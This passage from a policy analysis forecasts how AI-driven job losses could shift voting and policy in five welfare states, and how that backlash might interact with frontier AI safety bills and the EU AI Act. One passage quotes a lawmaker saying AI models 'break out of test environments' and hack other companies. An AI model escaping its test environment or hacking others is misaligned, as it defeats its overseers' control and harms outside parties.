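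A loss of 3 percent of jobs would come close to that threshold. About 96 of every 100 people in the labour force have jobs, so 2.9 of them would lose work. Unemployment would rise by 1.9 percentage points if two-thirds of those people kept looking for work, and by 1.4 if only half did.

Hall notes that the rule's estimates can't separate the effect of rising unemployment from that of falling output, because the two happened together in past recessions. AI could raise both unemployment and output. Suppose each extra point of economic growth is worth half a point of the vote to the president's party (an invented figure). If unemployment rose by two points while growth was three points faster, the party would lose only 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 points. Hall instead expects the growth to increase the loss, because people who are shut out of a boom may be angrier than people who suffer along with everyone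 else. No modern American election has provided a test of either view at this scale.

The part of the rule about incumbents also has a problem, since Hernandez Martinez and co-authors found no clear sign that mass layoffs in the United States hurt the party in office.

Hall also expects the reaction to spread well beyond those who lose their jobs. He cites the economist George Stigler, who observed in 1973 that recessions change the votes of far more people than they put out of work. Voters seem to judge the economy partly by how people like them are doing. A nurse with a secure job may therefore vote as if it were at risk when her daughter can't find a first job.

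### Which American party would turn first

Anton Leicht, a policy analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, predicted in August 2025 that Democrats would turn against AI over jobs sooner than Republicans. Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, gives four reasons:

- Democrats who already campaign against large corporations can add AI companies to the list, and the Trump administration's friendship with technology executives makes the attack harder to answer.
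- Republicans hold the White House, and a party has trouble campaigning against something that spread while it governed. Turning on AI would also split the coalition between its populists and its technology donors.
- The people most exposed are young, urban office workers, who lean Democratic.
- Republicans have another story available, in which AI costs some office jobs but creates blue-collar ones in building data centres.

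The evidence since then mostly supports him on direction but not on jobs. Free Systems' *AI is the Democratic Party's Next Villain* examined about 280,000 fundraising emails candidates had sent since 2017. Campaigns test these emails constantly, so the content shows what politicians think will move their supporters. Only 0.7 percent of Democratic emails in 2026 were about AI, but that was triple the share a year earlier, and Republicans were following slightly behind. Of the 73 Democratic emails about AI, 63 described it as a threat. The most common theme was money and corruption, at 26 percent, while jobs accounted for 12 percent, or about nine emails.

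Leicht's third reason is probably the weakest. Exposure has a partisan tilt, but Fortune (2026) notes that Arizona and Georgia, two swing states that Trump won, are also highly exposed. Voters can also agree across party lines on local questions. Mills quotes the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily, who saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in places that voted to restrict data centres.

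Leicht and Hall make the same prediction for 2028, when a Republican president will be answerable for the economy. Their predictions would differ if a Democrat won that election and AI kept displacing workers. Hall's rule implies that voters would then punish the Democrats. On Leicht's account, the Democrats' voters and economic message would still push them towards opposing AI, although his incumbency argument would now count against them.

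Leicht also warns that anger about jobs does not necessarily lead to support for AI regulation. A party can respond with jobs programmes or promises of new factories without regulating AI.

### How much voters are likely to care

In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus' *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* expected 11.7 percent to name it as the country's most important problem in January 2028. That would put AI between inflation (9 percent) and immigration (14 percent), using the figures forecasters quoted at the time, although all technology issues together had stayed below 0.5 percent for three years. Their forecast had been 19.3 percent in August 2025, so it fell during a year in which AI improved a great deal.

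Manifold's *Will AI be among the top 5 most important issues for voters*, a play-money market with few traders, gave a 64 percent chance in May 2026 that AI would be among the top five before the 2028 election. This is compatible with the Metaculus forecast. The Manifold market depends on how many people call an issue extremely or very important, which they can say about a dozen issues at once, while the Metaculus question depends on which problem people name unprompted.

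Noema's *The Next US Presidential Election Will Be About AI* (2026) makes a much stronger forecast than either, and there is little sign so far that it is coming true. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports an October Gallup poll in which the economy, health care and the war with Iran were the top issues. An 11.7 percent share would still be a large increase from the 1 percent who named AI as the main reason for their vote in November.

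### A worked forecast for one shock

None of these forecasts covers other countries, so the only way to compare welfare regimes is to build an estimate from the evidence on trade and robots. Suppose that AI removes 3 percent of jobs within two years in each of five countries. The gain for radical or populist parties, in percentage points, is then

extra vote = T × e × (1 − c) × p

T is the share of people who feel threatened, and e is how much feeling threatened increases a person's likelihood of voting for such a party. The welfare state removes a share c of this effect, and p is how easily voters can find a party that expresses their anger. When p is 1, finding one is as easy as in the Western European countries where researchers measured e.

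For Germany, the central estimate is 0.30 × 3.5 × (1 − 0.10) × 1 = 0.9 points.

| | Feel threatened (T) | Cushioning (c) | Party availability (p) | Extra vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 27% (20–40%) | 0 | 0.5 (0.25–1) | 0.5 points |
| Germany | 30% (20–40%) | 10% (0–42%) | 1 (0.75–1) | 0.9 points |
| Denmark | 25% (15–35%) | 20% (0–83%) | 0.8 (0.5–1) | 0.6 points |
| Italy | 35% (25–45%) | 10% (0–42%) | 0.7 (0.4–1) | 0.8 points |
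| South Korea | 50% (40–60%) | 0 | 0.4 (0.2–0.8) | 0.7 points |

Every number rests on an assumption, some much weaker than others.

- *Feeling threatened.* The American figure comes from Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, a Gallup report in which 27 percent of workers worried that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points in a year. The Korean figure is from the OECD survey of late 2024. The other three are guesses around that survey's average of 35 percent and its low of about 20 percent in Austria.
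- *Fear becomes a vote.* Many people already fear AI and hardly any vote on it. The calculation treats the shock as the event that turns existing fear into votes.
- *Vote effect.* The central value of 3.5 points is the gap that Anelli and co-authors found between people with high and low exposure to robots. The low value, 1.3 points, is their result for people who thought technology would destroy jobs. The high value, 9 points, is the gap in radical right voting between people at low and high risk of unemployment, and some of that gap surely has other causes.
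- *Cushioning.* Foster and Frieden's estimates imply that average labour market spending removes 42 percent of the effect of factory decline, and high spending removes 83 percent, compared with low spending. Germany and Italy count as average spenders, Denmark as a high one, and the United States and South Korea as low ones. The central values are only about a quarter of these maximums, because benefits haven't reliably calmed people who still have jobs.
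- *Parties.* These values are judgements. Germany has a large radical right party in opposition. Denmark's is split into several smaller ones. In Italy the largest one entered government in 2022, so it can't easily collect a protest vote. Two big parties dominate in the United States and South Korea.
- *People outside work.* Pensioners and others react as workers do, which is what happened in regions exposed to Chinese imports. If only people in work reacted, and they made up three-fifths of voters, every result would fall by two-fifths.

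Changing one input at a time, and leaving the others at their central values, shows which matters most.

| Input changed | United States | Germany | Denmark | Italy | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote effect (1.3 to 9) | 0.2–1.2 | 0.4–2.4 | 0.2–1.4 | 0.3–2.0 | 0.3–1.8 |
| Feeling threatened | 0.4–0.7 | 0.6–1.3 | 0.3–0.8 | 0.6–1.0 | 0.6–0.8 |
| Cushioning | none | 0.6–1.1 | 0.1–0.7 | 0.5–0.9 | none |
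| Party availability | 0.2–0.9 | 0.7–0.9 | 0.4–0.7 | 0.4–1.1 | 0.4–1.4 |

The vote effect changes the result most in all five countries. Cushioning has the second-largest effect in Denmark, where the range of possible values is widest. In the United States, Italy and South Korea, party availability matters more than the welfare state. The central estimates differ by only 0.4 points, so their order means little. The gain would be near zero in every country if all inputs were at their lowest values, and between 3 and 4.5 points if all were at their highest.

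Those upper figures could be too low for a country where the radical right is already large. If a threat to people's jobs raises its vote by a fixed proportion instead of a fixed number of points, the 3.5-point effect would become nearly 15 points for each threatened German voter, and the total German gain would be about 4 points instead of 0.9. The figures could also be too high, because AI threatens more women and graduates than robots did.

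People who lose their jobs add little to total support for radical parties. They make up 3 percent of workers, so even a 10-point rise in their support would raise the total by at most 0.3 points.

Two other methods give estimates above 0.5 points for the United States. Hall's rule implies that the president's party would lose around two points. The study of mass layoffs found that notices covering about 1 percent of a county's labour force raised the Democrats' margin by half a point, so three times as many layoffs might raise it by 1.5 points if the effect grows in proportion. Both estimates are larger because they include voters who switch to the other main party or stay at home. Most of the reaction in a two-party system would take these forms, so one to two points seems a better forecast than half a point.

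### Which policies would follow

A government can choose several of the five directions at once. The probabilities below all assume the same shock. Each is the chance that, within three years of the shock's start, the national government adopts a substantial new measure in that direction and defends it as a response to AI or to lost jobs. For Germany, Denmark and Italy, an EU law that the government supported also counts.

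| | United States (liberal) | Germany (conservative) | Denmark (social democratic) | Italy (southern European) | South Korea (East Asian) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation | 55% | 70% | 50% | 65% | 45% |
| Acceleration | 50% | 60% | 60% | 50% | 75% |
| Safety regulation | 45% | 25% | 25% | 20% | 25% |
| Protectionism | 40% | 35% | 35% | 40% | 15% |
| Job-protecting restriction | 25% | 40% | 15% | 35% | 35% |

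These forecasts are judgements, and any of them could easily be wrong by 15 points, so differences of 5 or 10 points between neighbouring entries mean little.

In the United States, compensation comes first because the safety net is thin. The clerk in the earlier comparison would run out of unemployment insurance after three to six months, and Congress extended unemployment benefits in both 2008 and 2020. Karger and colleagues also asked about a plan to pay workers displaced by automation 75 percent of their old salary for up to 18 months, which is more than Germany offers. About 62 percent of economists and 64 percent of the public supported it. Retraining was more popular, with support from 72 percent of economists and 79 percent of the public, so a law would probably include a good deal of it even though threatened workers like it less than others do.

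President Trump can veto bills until January 2029, which makes safety regulation and limits on workplace AI less likely, and he can accelerate AI by executive order. Restrictions to protect jobs rank last at the federal level because office workers have few unions to demand them. Hall would probably rank them higher, because he expects displaced workers to call for bans on AI in particular industries and for a right to refuse automation. States could adopt such rules sooner than Congress.

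German insiders are organised well enough to demand both money and protection. The government already has a suitable tool in short-time work, which it used heavily in 2009 and 2020. When a firm cuts employees' hours instead of dismissing them, the scheme tops up their pay. Works councils could press for a wider say over AI. But Germany depends on exports, and ministers would worry about falling behind. In an interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, Leicht, who has worked in German politics, calls the country a warning. He argues that strict dismissal law made carmakers slow to hire and change, and that when electric cars arrived, it couldn't save jobs at firms that were no longer competitive. A government that accepted this argument would choose to accelerate AI rather than restrict it.

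Denmark's is the only one of the three main types of welfare state where acceleration is the most likely response. Benefits are already high and long-lasting, which seems to reduce demand for more, and Danish unions have usually bargained over how people change jobs instead of trying to stop those changes. Protectionism ranks third because several parties offer tighter limits on foreign workers to voters who want someone to blame. The forecast depends on benefits staying as they are. If a government cut them to pay for rising unemployment, restoring them would quickly become the main demand.

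Italy has long handled industrial decline through early retirement and a fund that pays workers during temporary layoffs. Both suit older employees with permanent contracts, and a government could extend them quickly, so compensation is the most likely response. It would do little for young people without secure work. Italy also buys most of its AI from abroad, which makes foreign technology companies a convenient target for a nationalist government. Safety regulation is the least likely response, because EU law already covers much of it and nothing in the Italian evidence suggests strong demand for more.

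South Korean workers are the most worried of the five, but the economy depends on exporting chips and electronics, and governments have put growth before social policy for decades. Barriers against foreign technology could provoke retaliation against Korean exports. Pressure for limits would come through unions, so it might lead to agreements at large firms like Hyundai and is less likely to produce a national law. A job shock probably wouldn't make safety regulation more urgent, because a general AI law took effect in January 2026.

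### Fast and slow shocks

If the same 3 percent of jobs disappeared over ten years, governments would probably do much less. Losing 0.3 percent of jobs a year would barely raise the unemployment figures, so the shock would never reach Hall's threshold, and no single wave of layoffs would force parliament to act. The chance of new compensation might fall by half in every regime. Voters could still switch parties, as they did during Austria's slow factory decline. A slow shock therefore makes the outcome predicted by the status theory more likely, with rising support for the radical right and little policy aimed at AI.

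When job losses come quickly, how long unemployment benefits last becomes important. Suppose the payroll clerk loses her job in January 2027 and finds no other. In Florida, her unemployment insurance would end in April, 19 months before the presidential election. In Germany, her notice period and insurance would last until May 2028, when she would move to means-tested support, about nine months before the next federal election is due. In Denmark, a member of an unemployment insurance fund would still be receiving benefits in the summer of 2029. The same layoffs could cause anger within a year in the United States but only after two or three years in Denmark, by which time many people would have found other work.

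Speed also matters within a single occupation. In the ChinaTalk interview, Leicht suggests that a one-point rise in unemployment, or 20,000 layoffs in one place that the company blames on AI, would be enough to make AI job loss a national issue. The interviewer, Jordan Schneider, adds that almost everyone knows an accountant. On their view, Hall's two-point threshold is too high, at least for public attention. But attention doesn't necessarily turn into votes, as the data centre issue showed in 2026.

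### Dismissals and hiring freezes

Firms could cut 3 percent of jobs in two years without dismissing anyone, by replacing only two of every five workers who retire. If people work for about 40 years, 2.5 percent of the workforce retires each year, or 5 percent in two years. The whole loss would fall on newcomers, and about three in five of those who reached working age in those two years would not find a job. Real losses would combine dismissals with reduced hiring, but recent ones have fallen heavily on young people. Metaculus forecasters expect unemployment among new graduates to rise from 7.9 percent in 2027 to 9.5 percent in 2030.

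If AI reduces hiring of young people instead of causing layoffs, welfare states would differ much less. Outside Denmark, these young people would get almost no support, because most of it requires a previous job. Early retirement, the standard remedy for steelworkers, would not help them. The organised workers in established jobs who would otherwise demand restrictions in Germany, Italy and South Korea would have lost nothing.

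The direction of the vote could differ too. British graduates from exposed fields moved slightly towards redistribution and Labour between 2022 and 2024, not towards the radical right. Young people also vote less than older people, so a hiring freeze would move fewer votes directly than dismissals would, though their parents might make up for that. Leicht thinks a generation that studied hard and found nothing would win far more sympathy than displaced steelworkers did, because so many voters have children. Andrew Mamo, a Democratic adviser whom Mills quotes, heard the same worry during the campaign from young union members in Michigan, who feared spending years and borrowing money to learn a trade that AI might take.

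If hiring freezes dominate, the most likely policy is a subsidy for employing young people, which Leicht tentatively calls the least bad option. It counts as compensation, costs employers nothing and doesn't limit AI. Restrictions that protect jobs would become perhaps 10 percentage points less likely in Germany, Italy and South Korea. If dismissals of experienced staff dominate, they would become more likely by about the same amount, because the people affected would already belong to unions and works councils.

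### Early signs

Some of the inputs can be watched as they change.

| Sign | Latest reading | Change that should alter the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| US unemployment | Economists expect 5% in 2030 | A rise of two points that the public blames on AI would make Hall's forecast the best guide |
| US labour force participation | 62% in February 2026 | A fall below 60% before 2030 would point to the rapid scenario, even with low unemployment |
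| Workers who fear for their jobs | 27% in the US, September 2026 | A share above 40% would raise the American estimate by about half |
| Most important problem | Technology issues below 0.5% | A share of 10% would mean AI can decide national elections |
| Democratic fundraising emails | 0.7% about AI, of which 12% about jobs | Jobs becoming the main theme would strengthen Leicht's forecast |
| European radical right | Mostly favours investment in AI | A large party proposing limits on AI would add perhaps 15 points to job-protecting restriction there |
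| Experienced workers | No clear gap between exposed and other occupations | Dismissals of people over 30 would bring insiders into the conflict |
| Unemployment benefit | 24 months in Denmark, 12 in Germany | Cuts during a wave of layoffs would raise the estimates for both countries |

The forecast could also be too high. AI might stop improving, or firms might use it mainly to take on more work with the same staff. If hiring of young people in exposed occupations held steady for two years, that would be a good reason to lower every estimate.

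Evidence on the vote effect would be the most useful, because the forecasts depend on it more than on anything else. The first national election after a large wave of office layoffs should provide that evidence, if researchers can compare people whose employers cut staff with people in the same occupation whose employers did not. A 1-point gap between the two groups would imply a small backlash in every welfare state, while a 9-point gap would imply an increase of more than 2 points in Germany's radical vote, even with its current benefits.

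## What each kind of backlash would mean for AI governance

Anger about lost jobs would reduce the risk of serious harm from AI only if it led to rules for the companies that build the most powerful models, and nearly all of those companies are American or Chinese. A German robot tax might save thousands of office jobs but leave the risk of a catastrophe unchanged. A limit on how fast American companies may improve their models would affect both jobs and the risk of a catastrophe.

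The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), a U.S. bill on the most advanced ("frontier") AI models, defines serious harm as incidents in which a model helps to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion of property damage, for example by assisting with a biological weapon. An AI system that put a million clerks out of work would almost certainly fall outside that definition.

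### Where job protection and safety overlap

| Instrument | Effect on jobs | Effect on the risk of serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on how fast models may improve | Delays future displacement | Gives researchers and regulators time to catch up |
| Licence or approval before release | Protects jobs only if regulators may consider them | Can keep a dangerous model off the market |
| Tax on computing power | Depends on what it covers | Depends on what it covers |
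| Robot tax on ordinary software | Slows displacement | None |
| Ban on AI in one profession | Protects that profession | Very small |
| Tariffs on goods | May save some factory jobs | None, unless they cover AI chips |
| Limits on migration | Don't address AI displacement | Unclear, since AI companies hire both developers and safety researchers abroad |

Even policies that could both protect jobs and limit dangerous AI don't serve the two goals equally. If Congress froze the abilities of new models, banks could still replace payroll clerks with the models they already have, and many would. A tax on very large training runs would likewise reach a handful of developers without saving many jobs soon. A tax on everyday use would make replacing a clerk more expensive, but a company could still run a dangerous model inside its own laboratory.

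Illinois's ban on AI therapy changes what clinics can offer. The same model remains available to someone who wants help with a cyberattack.

### An economic case for slower adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, offer an argument for slowing AI that covers both job loss and other harms. They model an economy that can adopt a new technology one sector at a time. The technology makes output grow faster, but it may turn out to cause harms such as mass unemployment, disinformation and cyberattacks, and some sectors that adopt it can't go back.

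In simplified form, a sector should switch once

extra output now > µ × λ × η × loss if the sector is stuck

Here µ is the current belief that the technology will prove harmful, λ is the yearly chance that the harm appears if so, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman set these at 20, 5 and 50 percent, which gives a yearly risk of 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.5 percent. Even this small risk matters because the damage would be one to five times the sector's output and would continue. Each year without a disaster lowers µ, to about 8 percent after 20 years, so more sectors should gradually switch to the technology.

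If the technology raises growth from 2 to 2.6 percent a year, the best path takes about 40 years to cover every sector. If it raises growth to 3.8 percent, the path takes almost 60. The formula implies that adoption should start earlier in the higher-growth case, after about 9 years instead of 18, and then spread more slowly. The slower spread makes sense because a more capable technology does more damage if it goes wrong, and a short delay gives up little compared with the large gains still to come.

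Firms would adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage, so the ideal tax covers the part they don't bear. Suppose a disaster would cost society four times a sector's output but cost the sector's firms only twice that output. With the slower-growing technology, the formula gives a tax of about 70 percent of the sector's output in the first year. A sector whose firms would bear the full damage would pay no tax, whereas a uniform robot tax would charge both sectors the same rate. Where governments can't set a tax for each sector, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a "regulatory sandbox", which bars the technology from the most dangerous sectors until a set date and lets the rest use it.

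The model gives one justification for both job protection and safety, but it has limits as a guide to AI policy. The 40 and 60 years come from illustrative numbers. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed however widely it uses the technology. They note that early trials in a few sectors may be worthwhile if people learn about the risks by using the technology, and that faster adoption can be best if rules can prevent misuse. The model also has only one economy, so it leaves out foreign rivals that could gain from the delay. Finally, it concerns adoption, but a developer could lose control of a new AI model before any other firm had adopted it.

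### What worker anger could add to the American bills

By December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three substantial proposals on frontier AI, none of which is law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, limit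 how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

The sponsors argue mostly on safety grounds. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a release from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, Jacobs says companies' models "break out of test environments" and hack other companies, and none of the three sponsors mentions jobs. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff mentions economic disruption but argues mainly about the loss of control over AI agents.

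Worker anger could therefore bring new supporters, though not equally for every provision.

| Provision | Proposal | Likely appeal to threatened workers |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the growth of capabilities | SAFE | Strong, since they would give people time to adjust |
| Licence before release | MONITOR | Moderate, and stronger if the regulator could consider jobs |
| Human oversight of AI research | SAFE | Moderate as a principle, although it would protect few jobs directly |
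| Liability for unintended actions | SAFE | Weak, because an employer who replaces a clerk intends to do so |
| Government evaluators | SAFE | Weak, because they would look for dangers, not layoffs |

These ratings are judgements, and no pollster has asked threatened workers about the provisions. The liability rule might also discourage innovation. Gans (2024), in a paper on how quickly society should adopt AI, cites research in which patenting on medical implants fell by 35 percent after an extension of product liability became possible.

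Another difficulty is that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed, although the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once. If Congress passed it in spring 2027, those measures would start around the 2028 election, long after a clerk dismissed in Florida that spring had run out of unemployment benefits.

Lawmakers have already tried combining the two subjects. DLA Piper's *US Federal*, a law firm's briefing, describes the Great American AI Act, a draft that included both AI education and workforce provisions and frontier rules. It drew heavy criticism for overriding state laws, and the FRONTIER Act grew out of it. Policy Gradients, a policy newsletter, says the July version would still have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models, but generally left AI deployment and use to the states.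 None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws. Congress could therefore regulate the most powerful models while states decide whether an employer may use them to replace staff.

### Europe delayed the rules closest to workers

The European Union's AI Act shows that rules on jobs and rules on powerful models can change separately. Its "high-risk" category includes systems that screen job applicants, allocate tasks or help decide whom to dismiss. Companies that sell or use these systems must meet requirements such as human oversight. The first of these requirements were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

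The amendment didn't postpone the Act's separate rules for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025. These rules are the part of the law most closely related to catastrophic risk. The EU delayed the part that workers would notice most, even though many workers feared losing their jobs to AI.

Angry workers might now demand that the high-risk rules start earlier, but they would gain less than they might expect. The rules govern software that makes decisions about employees. They don't stop an employer from buying software that does the employees' work, so in 2028 a payroll clerk would be no better protected from replacement than she is now.

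### Do job votes help safety or crowd it out?

AI safety already has broad support in the United States, but few people treat it as urgent. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a September poll of 1,007 likely voters, 76 percent prioritized safety in AI and 12 percent prioritized innovation. Among Republicans, 73 percent chose safety. In *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026), 58 percent of voters opposed building AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything. Yet in the September poll that Gold described, AI ranked last among 13 issues that voters cared about.

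Supporters of a coalition hope that job loss will create the missing urgency. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that everyday worries about jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance could get extreme risks onto the political agenda. It quotes Alex McCoy, who leads left-wing coalition work at an advocacy group, as saying of these worries, "These are the things that people are feeling right now." *The current AI strategic landscape*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that only a disruptive event could mobilise the public and names job loss as a likely one. Another essay there, *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, says that almost no major safety organisation has tried to build coalitions. Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025), in *Position*, argue that AI safety should itself include the future of work and support for people who have to change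 jobs.

Anton Leicht made the opposing case in early 2025 in *AI Policy & Labor Politics*, arguing that jobs tend to dominate any debate they enter, because voters notice unemployment more easily than a possible catastrophe and parties have long experience promising jobs. Politicians could then turn to familiar measures, such as job guarantees or bans on automating certain tasks, and ignore proposals with no clear link to employment.

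Leicht's prediction has not come true so far. Although worry about jobs was widespread in late 2026, lawmakers' most ambitious bills were about loss of control and cyberattacks. But AI has not yet caused mass layoffs, so the prediction hasn't been properly tested.

His warning that AI could become one party's issue has more support. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors in July. Obernolte, the lead Republican, had not formally joined the revised bill by December, and the SAFE AI Act has only one Republican backer. Job politics may not be the reason, since the revision also changed the bill's contents. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported some cooperation elsewhere, with Hawley and the Democrat Richard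 Blumenthal pressing for a vote on their AI bill. A campaign against layoffs that mainly attacked Trump and his donors could make such cooperation harder.

A third worry is that popular anger will produce rules that miss the dangerous systems. jasmi.news' *AI populism's warning shots* describes people who think billionaires are forcing AI on the public and who don't much care whether a particular tool is useful or safe. They might oppose a driverless taxi as strongly as a model that can design weapons. Workers are also divided. Arnet's *Should Blue-Collar Workers Care About AI Taking White-Collar Jobs?* (2026) notes that the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers, whose members wire data centres, opposes moratoriums on building them.

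Leicht sees risks in every strategy open to safety advocates. If they ally with threatened workers, they may lose access to officials who favour technology. If they ally with the industry, a later backlash could defeat their proposals too. If they stay out, perhaps no party will care enough to pass costly rules. His example of an alliance with workers is SB 1047, a California bill that the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024, then signed the less demanding SB 53 a year later.

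Anger over job losses would probably help most with broad measures, such as licences or limits on pace, which a worker and a safety researcher can support for different reasons. It would do much less for technical work such as testing whether models give help with pathogens. Having bills ready before a wave of layoffs would matter a great deal, because a government under pressure will use whatever its officials have already drafted.

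### Compensation and protectionism

Compensation has little direct effect on the risk. It could reduce the risk indirectly by keeping voters away from parties that oppose international cooperation, or increase it by satisfying people who would otherwise have demanded a slower pace. AI companies already favour compensation. In *Special Edition* (2026), Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, compares the 2028 election with that of 1932 and calls for a new social contract.

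How governments pay for the transition matters more. If a strict safety law cut the value of AI shares by a fifth, the public wealth fund in the earlier example would have $48 billion a year to spend instead of $60 billion. Voters who received that money would have a reason to oppose the law. In the ChinaTalk interview, Leicht argues that giving the government shares in AI companies would backfire, and he prefers to fund the transition with corporate income tax. That would still link public revenue to AI profits, but less closely, because companies outside AI pay the tax too.

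Some forms of compensation also give workers a say in how employers use AI. *Strike while AI is hot*, by the British think tank IPPR, recommends that employers disclose their use of AI and consult staff about it, and that benefits follow people between jobs. Disclosure could help regulators learn where firms use AI, but they would learn little from it about what developers are testing internally.

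Protectionism could increase the risk of a serious AI accident if it led more countries to build their own frontier models. Suppose each developer independently has a 5 percent chance of a serious accident over some period (an invented figure). The chance of at least one accident would be 14 percent with three developers and 26 percent with six. New developers might be more careful than existing ones, but the need to catch up could also make them less careful. A country that replaced American models with a domestic model well behind the frontier would add much less danger. Tariffs on cars or limits on migration would have little effect on AI developers, but they could draw political attention away from a safety law.

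### The case for acceleration

Governments have serious reasons to choose acceleration, including the cost of the welfare state. If 3 percent of workers lost their jobs, wages made up half of national income, and each displaced worker cost the state 80 percent of a wage in benefits and lost taxes, the total cost would be 0.03 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 1.2 percent of national income a year. If AI made the economy grow one percentage point faster and the state collected 45 percent of the extra income, the added revenue would cover that annual cost in less than three years. If the state collected only 20 percent, because much of the profit went to foreign companies, it would take six. On this reasoning, Denmark would benefit from growth but would also need to tax AI effectively.

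The other main argument is that the United States could lose to a rival. Raw Story's *'People despise Trump' on red hot issue sweeping the nation* (2026) reports that Trump played down worries about AI by saying the United States must beat China. The argument has force because American safety rules would do little good if a less careful government developed the most powerful systems first, or could use them to threaten other countries. But fear of losing also pushes everyone to cut corners. In a 2016 model, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman found that competing teams skimp on safety to win, and that adding teams can increase the danger. How much a slowdown would hurt the United States depends on the size of its lead, which outsiders can estimate only roughly.

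Acceleration and safety don't always conflict. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, supports a bill that would require developers to be able to shut their systems down. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," he says in a quote published by Rep. Lieu's office, arguing that customers will trust AI more if its makers can control it. That is plausible for products sold to businesses, but a company in a close race could still release a model before its controls were ready.

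The effect of acceleration on the risk also depends on the country. In Denmark, it would mostly mean hospitals and offices adopting foreign models sooner, which could cause accidents but would barely speed up the development of frontier models. In the United States, faster permits for data centres would give leading developers more computing power to train stronger models.

### If countries go separate ways

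If Germany or Italy added limits on workplace AI while the United States and China sped up, frontier development would continue at nearly the same pace. The countries with limits would keep some jobs for longer, but their firms might lose business to foreign competitors that used AI freely, which could later turn voters against the limits.

Countries can set their own rules on whether an insurer may replace its clerks with AI, just as they can set their own dismissal laws. But they need common limits on developing dangerous models, because one developer outside those limits can put everyone at risk. They can therefore agree on safety rules even if they respond very differently to job loss, provided that trade disputes don't end the talks.

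There is some basis for common rules. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Washington research institute CSIS observes that international meetings have moved from safety towards investment and adoption. Yet it sees an emerging consensus that frontier developers should publish and follow safety plans. California's SB 53 requires such plans, and Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect how the state applies the law to affect AI governance abroad. But California's choices can't bind Chinese companies that don't operate in the state.

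Limits on the pace of AI development would require more cooperation. Rep. Whitesides's office describes a bill that would direct CAISI to track AI systems that improve other AI systems. The bill responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. In the ChinaTalk interview, Leicht argues that a pause wouldn't work but a coordinated slowdown might. Public opinion is least helpful in the two countries where it matters most, the United States and China, because Lundgren and Tallberg found no clear preference for international rules in either.

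Welfare states could make international coordination harder by causing pressure for an AI slowdown to build at different times in different countries. Unemployment insurance lasts much longer in Denmark than in the United States, so the US government might want a slowdown while the Danish government was still promoting adoption, and might have lost interest by the time Danish voters wanted one.
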